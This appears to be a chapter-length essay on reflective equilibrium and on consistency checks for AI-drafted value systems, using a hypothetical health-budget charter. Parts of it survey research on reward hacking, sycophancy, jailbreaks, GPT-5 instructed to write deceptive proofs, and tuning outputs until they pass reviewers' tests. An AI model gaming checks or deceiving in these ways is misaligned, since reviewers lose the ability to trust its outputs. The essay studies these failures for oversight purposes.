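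Training a system to win people's approval would also produce high fit. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which training gives a model a calm, institutional way of speaking that acknowledges every perspective and recommends compromise. A single moderate answer can then hide that people hold several incompatible views. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that AI assistants which help users follow their own moral principles risk becoming echo chambers and can hardly prompt moral improvement.

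The dilemma already appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to think and behave. Anthropic writes that it might want Claude's understanding of ethics eventually to exceed people's own. But it also asks Claude to keep "a strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior", partly because a plausible chain of reasoning can lead to conclusions that would be harmful to act on. The company reconciles the two by letting Claude explore and discuss unusual conclusions more freely than it acts on them. A ministry could similarly publish the charter's most surprising verdicts for debate and put only the rest into effect.

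Debate would help because it lets the public adjust its judgments too, which the score alone doesn't allow. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests tracing where two conflicting equilibria diverged. The disagreement might come from the starting judgments, a later revision, or a principle that one side never considered. At each point, people can ask whether they still think they made the better choice. If the charter departs from public opinion on disabled patients because it relies on a study that most people haven't heard of, the public may well change its mind.

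The public may also come to accept a proposal because the system is persuasive. Reviewers could reduce this risk by splitting the system's argument into its premises and asking one group about each premise without showing them the conclusion. If they accept the premises and the conclusion follows, the departure from human judgments looks more like an improvement. If people accept the premises only when the system presents the whole case, reviewers should suspect that its rhetoric persuaded them. This test is a form of Daniels's demand for independent support, but it isn't proof, since people can be wrong about premises too.

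### Which judgments to hold fixed

Reviewers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a few judgments that no proposal may violate. If they decide that the public is right about the two disability cases, they must reject the short charter, whatever the weights. Rawls called such judgments "provisional fixed points", and his examples included convictions against racial discrimination and religious intolerance. He meant "provisional" seriously, and allowed that reflection might radically change a person's sense of justice.

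Confidence alone is a poor basis for choosing which human judgments to measure fit against, because people can be well informed, calm, disinterested and still confidently wrong. A better judgment would also pass the rewording tests that reviewers apply to AI systems. People's preferences in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment failed such a test, since they changed with the wording. Asking experts instead of the public doesn't remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgments shifted with the wording and order of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

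The public's judgments may also be preferable to philosophers'. Philosophers tend to have theories already, so their verdicts on particular cases aren't independent of the principles those verdicts are supposed to test. The political theorist Alice Baderin therefore proposes using the public's judgments about cases while leaving the theorizing to philosophers. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit went further in a study of social disadvantage, revising their theory in response to interviews with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. The charter's reviewers would have good reason to include disabled patients, but some of these patients would have a stake in the result, so Rawls's filter would exclude the people who know most about the subject.

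Doctors may have different fixed points from other people. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a scarce treatment, where medical ethics may call for every effort to save the individual patient, while general ethics may call for dividing the treatment fairly across the population. The reviewers could rank one ethic above the other or look for a compromise, but averaging the two groups' judgments without saying so would hide that choice.

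Third, a fixed point may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic gives Claude seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It concedes that treating these as uncrossable may sometimes be a mistake, but considers reliability more important. This reasoning only partly applies to the charter. Claude can always obey all seven rules at once by refusing to act, whereas a ministry that declines to fund a treatment is still deciding who gets care. The ministry's fixed points can conflict, so it should keep them few and check them against each other first.

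### Prejudiced and unreasonable starting points

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that people's initial confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. If the starting judgments are prejudices, careful adjustment may only make those prejudices more consistent with each other.

Peter Singer made this objection more specific. Many people think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Singer argues that the first reaction is an evolved emotional response to a kind of violence humans have long faced, whereas killing someone by diverting a trolley has been possible only for the last century or two. He thinks this difference has no moral importance. If he is right, the public's reluctance to let an identifiable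 patient die for the sake of a vaccination programme may have a similar origin, and a charter that ignored this reluctance would score lower on fit with human judgments because it was less parochial.

Defenders reply that this objection mainly affects the narrow version. In the wide version, Singer's evolutionary argument is a background theory, and anyone who accepts it can discount the reaction to the footbridge. Singer answers that a method which absorbs every criticism this way is close to vacuous. Scanlon accepts much of that charge, but points out that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgments justified, or excluding one, before reflection begins.

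The defenders' reply seems right for a person thinking through her own views with no deadline. It's less satisfactory for reviewers who need a result, because they must eventually decide whether Singer's argument disqualifies the public's judgments about identifiable patients, and the score depends on their answer.

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath took the objection further by imagining someone whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required. If the method accepts considered judgments whatever their content, this person could follow it and reach equilibrium while holding a monstrous view. The formula has the same weakness because it counts agreements and implications regardless of what they're about. If the public had thought that disability should count against patients, a charter that said so could have scored as well as one that protected disabled patients.

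One reply compares this person with a scientist who is irrevocably committed to creationism. Her conclusions will be unreasonable even if she follows the procedures of research, and few people would blame the scientific method for that. Scanlon adds that even a conscientious search for equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the resulting principles are justified. Both points are a fair defence of the method, but they also imply that an unreasonable view can get a perfect score, which matters when the method is used to test proposals. To exclude such views, reviewers need some other way to recognize an unreasonable starting point, which is easy with random killing but much harder with a prejudice that everyone shares.

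The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives a more hopeful reply, which *Understanding* (2026) applies to the assurance of engineered systems. She argues that a wrong account is hard to bring into equilibrium, because its defender has to ignore so much that she would normally consider. This argument probably holds for the random killer, who would have to explain away nearly everything else she believes about people. It is weaker against a view with one error, such as giving future patients the wrong weight, because that error may conflict with very little else in the view.

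*The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) argues, more fundamentally, that the method describes people's moral sensibilities but doesn't explain how they could have moral knowledge. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends a wide and radical version, replies that there is little alternative, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. If both are right, fit with considered judgments is the best evidence reviewers can get, but it is primarily evidence about people and only indirectly about morality.

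### More than one equilibrium

The method can lead to different results even from a single starting point. Beisbart and colleagues show this with an example of seven statements. A person begins by accepting statements 3 to 7. Statement 1 would make a good principle because it implies 3, 4 and 5, but it contradicts 6. Statement 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, but it contradicts 4. She can't adopt both 1 and 2, because they are inconsistent.

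The computer repeatedly picks the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and stops when neither changes. In the run the paper describes, it first chose statements 2 and 3 as joint principles, then dropped 3 because one principle was simpler than two. She ended up with statement 2 as her only principle, having kept three of her five starting commitments, reversed one and dropped one. Starting with statement 1 would have led to an equally good result with a different reversal. The computer chose between them at random.

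Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and never lowers the score. But it doesn't always find the best position. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended at the highest possible score, and in 75% of those the principles and commitments matched completely. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

The problem is worse with many people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to make the community converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how members deliberated.

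Brophy reports the usual reply that people can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence. This may break some ties, but explanatory power and simplicity need weights too. Scanlon accepts that if two equilibria survive scrutiny equally well, both may be justified. The minister can adopt only one charter, but knowing that two are equally systematic and equally faithful to what people think would let her put the choice to a vote without pretending that the drafting system has worked out the answer.

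### Proposals and results for language models

Most recent work connecting reflective equilibrium with language models consists of proposals. Brophy argues that developers already do something like reflective equilibrium when they write principles for a model, test its behaviour against them and retrain it. The main difference he sees is that developers usually keep the principles fixed while changing the behaviour, and he would let problem cases change the principles too. His argument about how to understand and improve training is philosophical, and it doesn't show that models trained this way would have better values.

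Neuman suggests that models could support a computational version of the wide method, because they can compare principles, generate counterexamples and spot inconsistent judgments. This seems plausible, and it might help with the problem that no person can consider every relevant argument. Neuman also cautions that a model may produce a polished reconciliation where people still disagree. The paper's data compare people's and models' verdicts on moral dilemmas while varying the identities of those involved, so they bear more on whether models are impartial than on whether they can reach an equilibrium. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* also uses reflective equilibrium as an analogy for how training reconciles competing moral aims.

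Beisbart and colleagues stated the method precisely and ran it, but only on seven statements with every logical connection supplied in advance. Their model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, although they suggest building background theories into the connections between statements. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, object that formal models of this kind have used very simple sets of beliefs and usually involved no learning. They offer an account that works with real language models, along with a theorem and preliminary experiments that link coherence to accuracy. The theorem's guarantee depends on how closely the model's original training already approximates the source of the right answers.

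## What happens when a model is optimised for coherence

People who seek reflective equilibrium revise their views a few at a time until the views fit together. Researchers can now run a similar search automatically on a language model's answers. Some use it to find correct answers without labels, which has worked surprisingly well. Others train models to be consistent, with mixed results. A developer could do both with the health-budget charter, using coherence to build the system that drafts it and then training that system to pass the reviewers' checks.

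### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which trains a model without giving it any right answers. They start with a pretrained model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, and a few thousand unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. The method then looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score:

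$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model predicts the label $y_i$ of each claim $x_i$ given all the other claims and their labels. $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

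There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search starts from about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labelled claims, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps every change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with bad initial labels. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

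One example has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that one claim in each pair is true and the other false. A labelling that calls lying and cheating more harmless is therefore as consistent as one that calls honesty and correct code more harmless. The second gets a higher score because of what the model has already learned about the word "harmless".

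ICM was nearly as accurate as training on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions (77.0% versus 78.1%) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (90.9% versus 92.0%). It was more accurate than training on human annotators' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (68.0% versus 65.5%).

Wen and colleagues also asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled the posts with perfect consistency, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test questions. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on correct labels. The human labels counted as consistent as long as they never marked both posts in a pair as the one more likely to be by a man, and people can follow that rule perfectly while guessing.

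Mutual predictability contributed more to ICM's success than the penalty for contradictions. Without the penalty, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, though on the chatbot replies the search almost always ended up giving every claim the same label. An older method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside a model for a signal that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation. It relies on this simple consistency and on confidence, and reached only 63% on TruthfulQA. Most of the checks reviewers could run on the charter resemble the penalty, in that they can rule out some bad answers but do little to pick out the good ones.

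The researchers deliberately built one task that ICM couldn't solve. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of each pair, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

### Why the most coherent answers are sometimes right

Qiu and colleagues explain both the successes and the failure by defining coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a whole set of answers together. In one example, a model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and splits the other 70% evenly among four combinations of other sauces, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is the least likely answer for burgers alone, at 30%, compared with 35% each for mustard and anything else. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because every other pair has a probability of at most 17.5%.

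The most coherent answers are therefore the ones that the model's training makes most probable as a whole, and they are right only if that training was a good guide. Qiu and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose someone has $N$ known correct answers, and chooses a full set of answers by combining agreement with those $N$ and coherence. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1-\sqrt{\frac{4b+2\log_2(e/\delta)}{N}}$$

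where $b$ is the number of bits the model needs to spell out all the right answers. An answer to which it gives a 50% chance costs one bit, and an answer it is nearly sure of costs almost nothing. With 10,000 known answers and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees about 80% accuracy if the right answers cost 100 bits. If they cost 2,500 bits, it guarantees nothing.

Nobody knows the correct verdict on any value proposal, so $N$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence can still work without new labels because the model's earlier training has already supplied the equivalent. They also warn that on questions outside the model's training data, $b$ can grow without limit and the damage to accuracy can be arbitrarily large.

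In one encouraging experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, and used a tiny model as the judge. When the judge scored the solutions directly, it gave higher scores to the deceptive ones. The researchers also measured how much better each group of about five related solutions fitted together than the individual scores would predict, and the honest solutions scored higher on this measure. However, GPT-5 had been instructed to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same measure would reveal deception that arose in some other way.

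They also answer the worry that a search for coherence might settle on something like a conspiracy theory. They argue that a pretrained model knows so much that most false but coherent accounts start with a low score. They add that incoherence with new observations, such as the idea of universal human rights, almost always exposed ideologies such as the defence of slavery. The example doesn't help them much, because universal rights are an idea rather than an observation like an eclipse, and a defender of slavery could reject that idea without contradicting himself.

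### Features more salient than truth

In the standard benchmarks, the most prominent feature of a claim is usually whether it is true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where this isn't so. They tested contrast-consistent search, several related methods that read a model's internal activity, and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous answers. They didn't test ICM itself. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024.

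One dataset consisted of political statements rated by fact-checkers. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In another test, the mathematics problems included a remark from a character who agreed with one of the solutions. Adding this remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, even though it was unrelated to which solution was right. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect and a change of tense had almost none, which suggests that the methods' labels reflect whichever feature is most salient to the model.

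A drafting system built this way could have the same fault. Its developer might ask it to label verdicts as fair or unfair, but its labels might mostly reflect whether a verdict sounds like something a health ministry would publish. The labels would be consistent with each other, and the reviewers would have no answer key to show them that the system wasn't judging fairness.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method should report high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. On their measure, where 50% means about equal confidence in both, no method without correct labels for the task reached 60%. So high confidence from such a method that the worst-off should have priority is almost no evidence that they should.

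A third test, ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones, is closer to reviewing a charter in which most verdicts are sound and a few are terrible. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used no labels scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One method that learned from correct labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with the larger model. This gives some reason to hope that reviewers could train a system on moral questions with uncontroversial answers and then use it on harder ones. But the same method was among those that followed political leaning instead of accuracy.

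### Values that human writing does not contain

These results suggest that optimising for coherence can bring out a concept the model already has, provided nothing else stands out more. Whether this helps produce a value proposal meant to improve on human morality therefore depends largely on whether the improvement comes from concepts the model already has.

Some new moral conclusions follow from principles that people already accept. For example, people have written a great deal about counting every life equally. A model searching for coherence might apply that principle to patients who will fall ill in thirty years and conclude that the charter should give their life-years the same weight as anyone else's. It could reach this conclusion even if few people have drawn it in writing.

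The search would treat a value that doesn't follow from anything in the training text the same way as the preference for poems about the sun. Even if the value is correct, verdicts based on it would be harder for the model to predict from each other than verdicts based on a familiar value, so the search would score them lower and replace them.

The comparison may not hold for moral truth, if there is such a thing. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose an arbitrary preference, whereas a true moral principle might connect with much else that the model has learned. Researchers could look for evidence of this by training a model only on text written before a major moral change and seeing whether searching for coherence leads it to the later view. They would have to assume that the change was an improvement, but most people would agree that the abolition of slavery was.

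For values, Qiu and colleagues suggest starting from a model that developers have trained to behave well, because bad behaviour would then be improbable and so incoherent. This would apply the developers' chosen values to new cases, but it wouldn't test whether those values were good. Qiu and colleagues concede that even a small flaw in the starting model can have arbitrarily large effects on alignment once the search begins.

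### Prompts and patches

Developers can also try to make a model's answers more consistent directly, as Fluri and colleagues did using only instructions. For the negation check, they told the model to work out the opposite question first, then answer both together. For the paraphrase check, they told it to rewrite the question in a standard form and answer that. The table shows how many of GPT-4's forecasts then had strong violations.

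| Instructions | Negation (of 175) | Paraphrase (of 104) | Bayes' rule (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 13 | 30 |
| Work out the opposite question | 5 | 18 | 35 |
| Rewrite in a standard form | 22 | 15 | 32 |

The negation instructions worked well on the negation check but slightly worsened the paraphrase results. The other instructions didn't help with the check they were written for. Differences of five questions could easily be chance, so the table doesn't prove that improving one kind of consistency damages another, but it does give reason to doubt that improving one kind improves the rest. Fluri and colleagues had hoped it would, because developers can only train on a limited list of checks.

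Paleka and colleagues tried a more mathematical repair, ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model two logically related questions, calculates the trades that would earn the guaranteed profit in their arbitrage metric, and uses the resulting prices as the new forecasts. If the model gives 0.5 to one wording of a question and 0.6 to another, the repaired forecast is about 0.55. One round isn't enough, because if a third wording gets 0.7, the same repair moves the second wording to about 0.65, and the first two still disagree. They therefore repeated the process up to four times. This quickly becomes expensive, so they tested only GPT-4o-mini and a few of their ten checks.

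The repaired forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to repair them, but they did not reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy.

The proof that some consistent set of forecasts always beats an inconsistent one covers the set as a whole, so it doesn't conflict with the lack of any gain in accuracy. If the event doesn't happen, averaging forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 to get 0.55 makes the first worse and the second better. When the model's direct answer was the better of the two, averaging makes it less accurate.

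### Training models to be consistent

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The method records the model's answer to a plain question, adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it did before. One version trains the model to match the words of its original answer, and another trains it to match its original internal activity as it reads the question.

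Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller Gemma models less sycophantic without lowering their general knowledge scores. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the model and to four more kinds of unwanted behaviour, with competitive results.

The method trains a model to repeat its answer to the plain question, right or wrong, when the question is worded differently. It doesn't teach new good behaviour, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. If the drafting system would refuse a disabled patient treatment when asked plainly, this training would teach it to refuse her however the reviewers described her case.

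Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the plain answer is already bad. They gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour in general, in 72% of runs. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. The kind that matches internal activity cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and raised sycophancy by 19.

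Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training affected reward hacking and sycophancy differently because it suppresses behaviour that varies from one prompt to another and strengthens behaviour that doesn't. Reward hacking took many forms, from repeating identical questions to guessing the test cases, so the models' answers had little in common. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own first answers without selecting any for consistency, and sycophancy barely changed.

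The danger may be smaller for models already trained on human feedback in the ordinary way. Sycophancy hardly rose in Llama models with that training, compared with about 20 points in versions that had only learned to predict text. All of the faults were also artificial. Still, a moral error that runs through a whole charter, such as giving future patients too little weight in every case, looks more like the sycophancy than the reward hacking. Consistency training would probably not remove it and might make it harder to change.

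Despite these risks, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a general case for training models to be self-consistent. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't correct faults that show only when several answers are compared. They propose adding a consistency score to the usual training objective, which must stay because a model trained for consistency alone could become too cautious to say anything definite enough to contradict. In mathematics, the usual objective can reward correct answers, but on moral questions it would have to reward answers that people approve of, so the drafting system would also learn people's mistakes.

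### Goodhart's law

A broader problem arises once developers know which checks reviewers will use. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern turned this into the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

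*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A system can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose the score given to outputs A, B and C depends partly on quality and partly on a superficial feature that C has a lot of. In ordinary use the score is a fair guide to quality, because A scores higher than B and C rarely appears, and average quality is 0.74. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring output will always produce C, and quality falls to 0.4.

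Optimising for coherence does more harm when it is easier to get a high score without high quality. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), raising a score remains useful when very large gaps between score and goal are rarer than very good outcomes. As large gaps become more common, raising the score further stops helping and eventually does harm. Consistency checks are probably at the harmful end of this range, because they are easy to pass without good answers. A forecaster can pass by answering 50% to everything, and a charter can pass by leaving hard cases unranked or listing every feature of a patient as relevant.

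A developer can weaken the checks without training on them. Suppose one in a hundred bad charters would pass the reviewers' tests by luck. If the developer runs the same tests in private and has the system write a fresh draft after each failure, the chance that at least one of 300 bad drafts passes is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The reviewers see only the draft that passes. A pass is then much weaker evidence that the charter is good, and the reviewers can't tell this from the charter itself, so they would have to ask how many drafts there were.

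*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case in which training a model to raise one score made a second score useless. The training rewarded superficial features of good legal writing, and the second score was meant to detect whether the model was overdoing them. Before training, this diagnostic score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and the answers were a mixture of right and wrong. Afterwards, nearly every answer scored about 0.99 and nearly every answer was wrong, so the score no longer distinguished between answers. Much of the fall in accuracy came from the model no longer giving its answers in the required format, which anyone reading them would notice, whereas bad principles in a charter would be harder to spot.

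Qiu and colleagues saw milder signs of the same problem. Their search for coherence raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from about 25% to 36%. But in early trials, the search sometimes got stuck on a narrow set of answers that they suspect were coherent but poor. They made it more stable by drawing half of the new answers from the original model. After many rounds, the text could also become unnatural to human readers. They recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, but reviewers can't measure the accuracy of a charter.

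### Checks that the developer has not seen

The obvious defence is to keep some checks secret. ArbitrageForecaster did not improve on other checks when trained on the negation check, which suggests this defence can work. If it had improved on every check without becoming more accurate, secret checks could not have distinguished tuning from accuracy. A charter that does much better on published checks than on secret ones has probably been tuned to the published ones.

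The secret checks need to differ in kind from the published ones, because a system trained to give patients called Anna and Fatima the same priority will probably pass the same test with any other names. Reviewers could, for example, publish the rewording tests and keep the budget tests secret.

Secret checks also become less effective with repeated use. If the developer learns whether each charter passed and can submit another, it gradually ends up optimising for the secret checks too, as in the example of the 300 drafts. Reviewers should therefore limit the number of submissions and replace used checks.

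Another option is to create new checks for each system. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial agent write the checks that it expects the model to fail. Developers would then have no fixed list to train on. Fluri and colleagues' program, which searched specifically for inconsistent chess positions, found far more serious failures than random testing did. Pres and colleagues go further and propose training a model to write inputs that would make the model itself break a given rule. For the charter, the system would look for pairs of cases on which it would contradict one of its own principles.

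However, an adversary has no special ability to find moral errors. If the developer repairs each inconsistency the adversary finds, the system becomes very hard to catch in a contradiction. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster could hardly achieve this without a consistent model of the world. That seems plausible for forecasts. The equivalent for values would be a consistent moral outlook, which could still be wrong.

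### Checkers that share the same errors

Running many checks requires automation, and Pres and colleagues propose using language models to write the related questions and judge whether the answers agree. Adding a second model may make up for some of the first one's mistakes, but it helps less if both make the same ones.

Suppose each checker misses a given contradiction with probability $p$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. Both miss it with probability

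$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of contradictions and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%. With a correlation of 1 they miss 20%, so the second checker adds nothing.

Africa and Mani provide some evidence that similar models share errors. They compared the training answers that Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters produced for the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy, where both tended to produce the same validation and praise. The larger model would therefore probably miss much of the sycophancy if it were used to check the smaller one. Sycophancy still got worse when a separate reward model, trained to rate answers, chose the training examples. But that reward model was built on the 8-billion-parameter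 Llama, so this doesn't show that a checker from another model family would also have failed.

The same doubt applies to the most ambitious test of ICM. Wen and colleagues used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels for which replies were better. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a larger model from the same company, then scored the assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. If the two Claude models have similar criteria for a good reply, some of the assistant's high safety score may reflect agreement between them.

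Voting among checkers does not correct errors that most of them share. Canavan and colleagues combined many different signals from inside one model, hoping that at least some would track the truth. No combination was reliable across the tests, though combinations sometimes resisted misleading features better than single signals did, and one kind tracked factual accuracy when nearly everything else tracked political leaning.

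Reviewers can avoid some shared errors by using language models only where they have to. Once the drafting system has given its verdicts, an ordinary program can search them for cycles or test the system's budget choices without relying on any model's judgment. For other checks, reviewers can use models from different developers and plant known contradictions in a sample charter to see which ones each checker misses. However, this only tests for contradictions that somebody thought of, and models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing. If some group of patients is underrepresented in that writing, the drafting system may leave them out of the charter, and both the automated checkers and the human reviewers may miss the omission.

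## Why a coherent but wrong value system passes

A charter that leaves out a whole group of patients can still be coherent. Suppose the drafting system offers a second version of the health-budget charter that counts only citizens' life-years but is otherwise identical to the original. It gives no weight to the life-years of a foreign resident who has paid taxes for thirty years. The ministry can afford one of three programmes. The worst-off and disabled patients would do equally well under each, so the choice depends on life-years.

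| Programme | Life-years for citizens | Life-years for other residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart unit | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Cancer screening | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Clinic near the port | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The charter that counts everyone ranks the clinic first and the heart unit last, and the citizens-only charter reverses the whole order, so they can't both be right. But neither ranking contains a cycle or a contradiction, and a system could stick to either one however the reviewers worded the question. A mistaken charter therefore passes the consistency checks, whichever of the two the reader thinks is wrong.

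The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had the same difficulty with whole moral theories. He thought utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize everyone's happiness, and rational egoism, the view that each person should maximize their own, were both coherent. But they conflict, and he found no higher principle to decide between them. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) notes that he called this an "ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in practical reason.

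### Changes of values that formal checks miss

Both charters rank programmes with the same formula:

$$U = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of life-years that patient $i$ would gain, and $w_i$ is the weight the charter gives them. The original charter gives everyone a weight of 1, and the citizens-only charter gives foreigners a weight of 0. Whatever the weights, each programme gets a single number, and a ranking by numbers can't contain a cycle, so a charter that gave citizens a weight of 0 and foreigners a weight of 1 would pass too.

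The argument works for any formal check. Such a check requires the answers to related questions, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, to stand in some relation $Q$. Let $T$ be a change of values that replaces each answer $y$ with $T(y)$, and suppose the change never affects whether the relation holds:

$$Q(y_1, \dots, y_n) \iff Q(T(y_1), \dots, T(y_n))$$

Suppose that applying a transformation $T$ to a proposal's verdicts never changes whether the proposal passes. If the right proposal passes and $T$ alters even one of its verdicts, the altered version is wrong but also passes. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because $T$ doesn't change whether a proposal passes those either.

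The most extreme change of this kind is to reverse every preference. If a system ranks X above Y, Y above Z and X above Z, the reversed system ranks Z above Y, Y above X and Z above X, which is also transitive. The reversed system also passes the tests that involve gambles. Suppose the original system gives three programmes utilities of 3, 2 and 1, so it is indifferent between the middle one and a coin toss between the other two. The reversed system gives them utilities of −3, −2 and −1, so the coin toss is worth −2 and the system is still indifferent. A system that ranked outcomes higher the less health they produced would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory as well as one that ranked them higher the more health they produced.

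Formal checks can still rule out almost all patterns of verdicts. Ten programmes form 45 pairs, so there are $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns. A search for cycles rejects all but 3.6 million of them, about one in ten million. But the remaining patterns are all the possible rankings of the ten programmes, including the best ranking and its exact reverse, and the search gives no reason to prefer any of them.

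The budget test is a partial exception, because it makes a small moral assumption that more treatment is better than less. Reviewers would notice a system that wanted as little treatment as possible, because it would leave its money unspent. But a budget spent entirely on cosmetic surgery would still pass. Andrews acknowledges that the beliefs and goals of a model that satisfies all the axioms "could be terrible".

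Forecasts have the same weakness. A forecaster who swapped two candidates' names in every prediction would be just as consistent, but the election result would reveal the mistake.

### Fanatics, Tuesdays and Caligula

Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, argues that bad values don't have to involve bad reasoning. Drawing on G. E. Moore, he points out that two people could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong needn't have misunderstood a concept or made a mistake in logic. He concludes that if people have any moral knowledge, some of it must come from intuition.

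Hare's fanatic is the best-known case of someone who applies a terrible rule consistently. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare imagines a Nazi who is shown convincing evidence of his own Jewish descent. Most Nazis would give up the rule that Jews should die rather than apply it to themselves and their families, but the fanatic would still apply it. Since he makes no exception for himself, he already treats like cases alike, and that requirement gives him no reason to stop.

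Hare thought that such people were rare. But the ordinary Nazi fails Hare's test because he wants to live, which isn't a requirement of logic. An AI system has nothing comparable at stake in a health budget, so it can easily say yes when reviewers ask whether it would accept the citizens-only charter if it were a foreign patient. Hare's test is therefore probably weaker for machines than for people.

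Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, invented a man with "Future Tuesday Indifference". He cares equally about his whole future, except that he doesn't care at all about future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday. In an interview in the magazine *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) called this attitude purely imaginary and compared it with the common habit of caring more about the near future.

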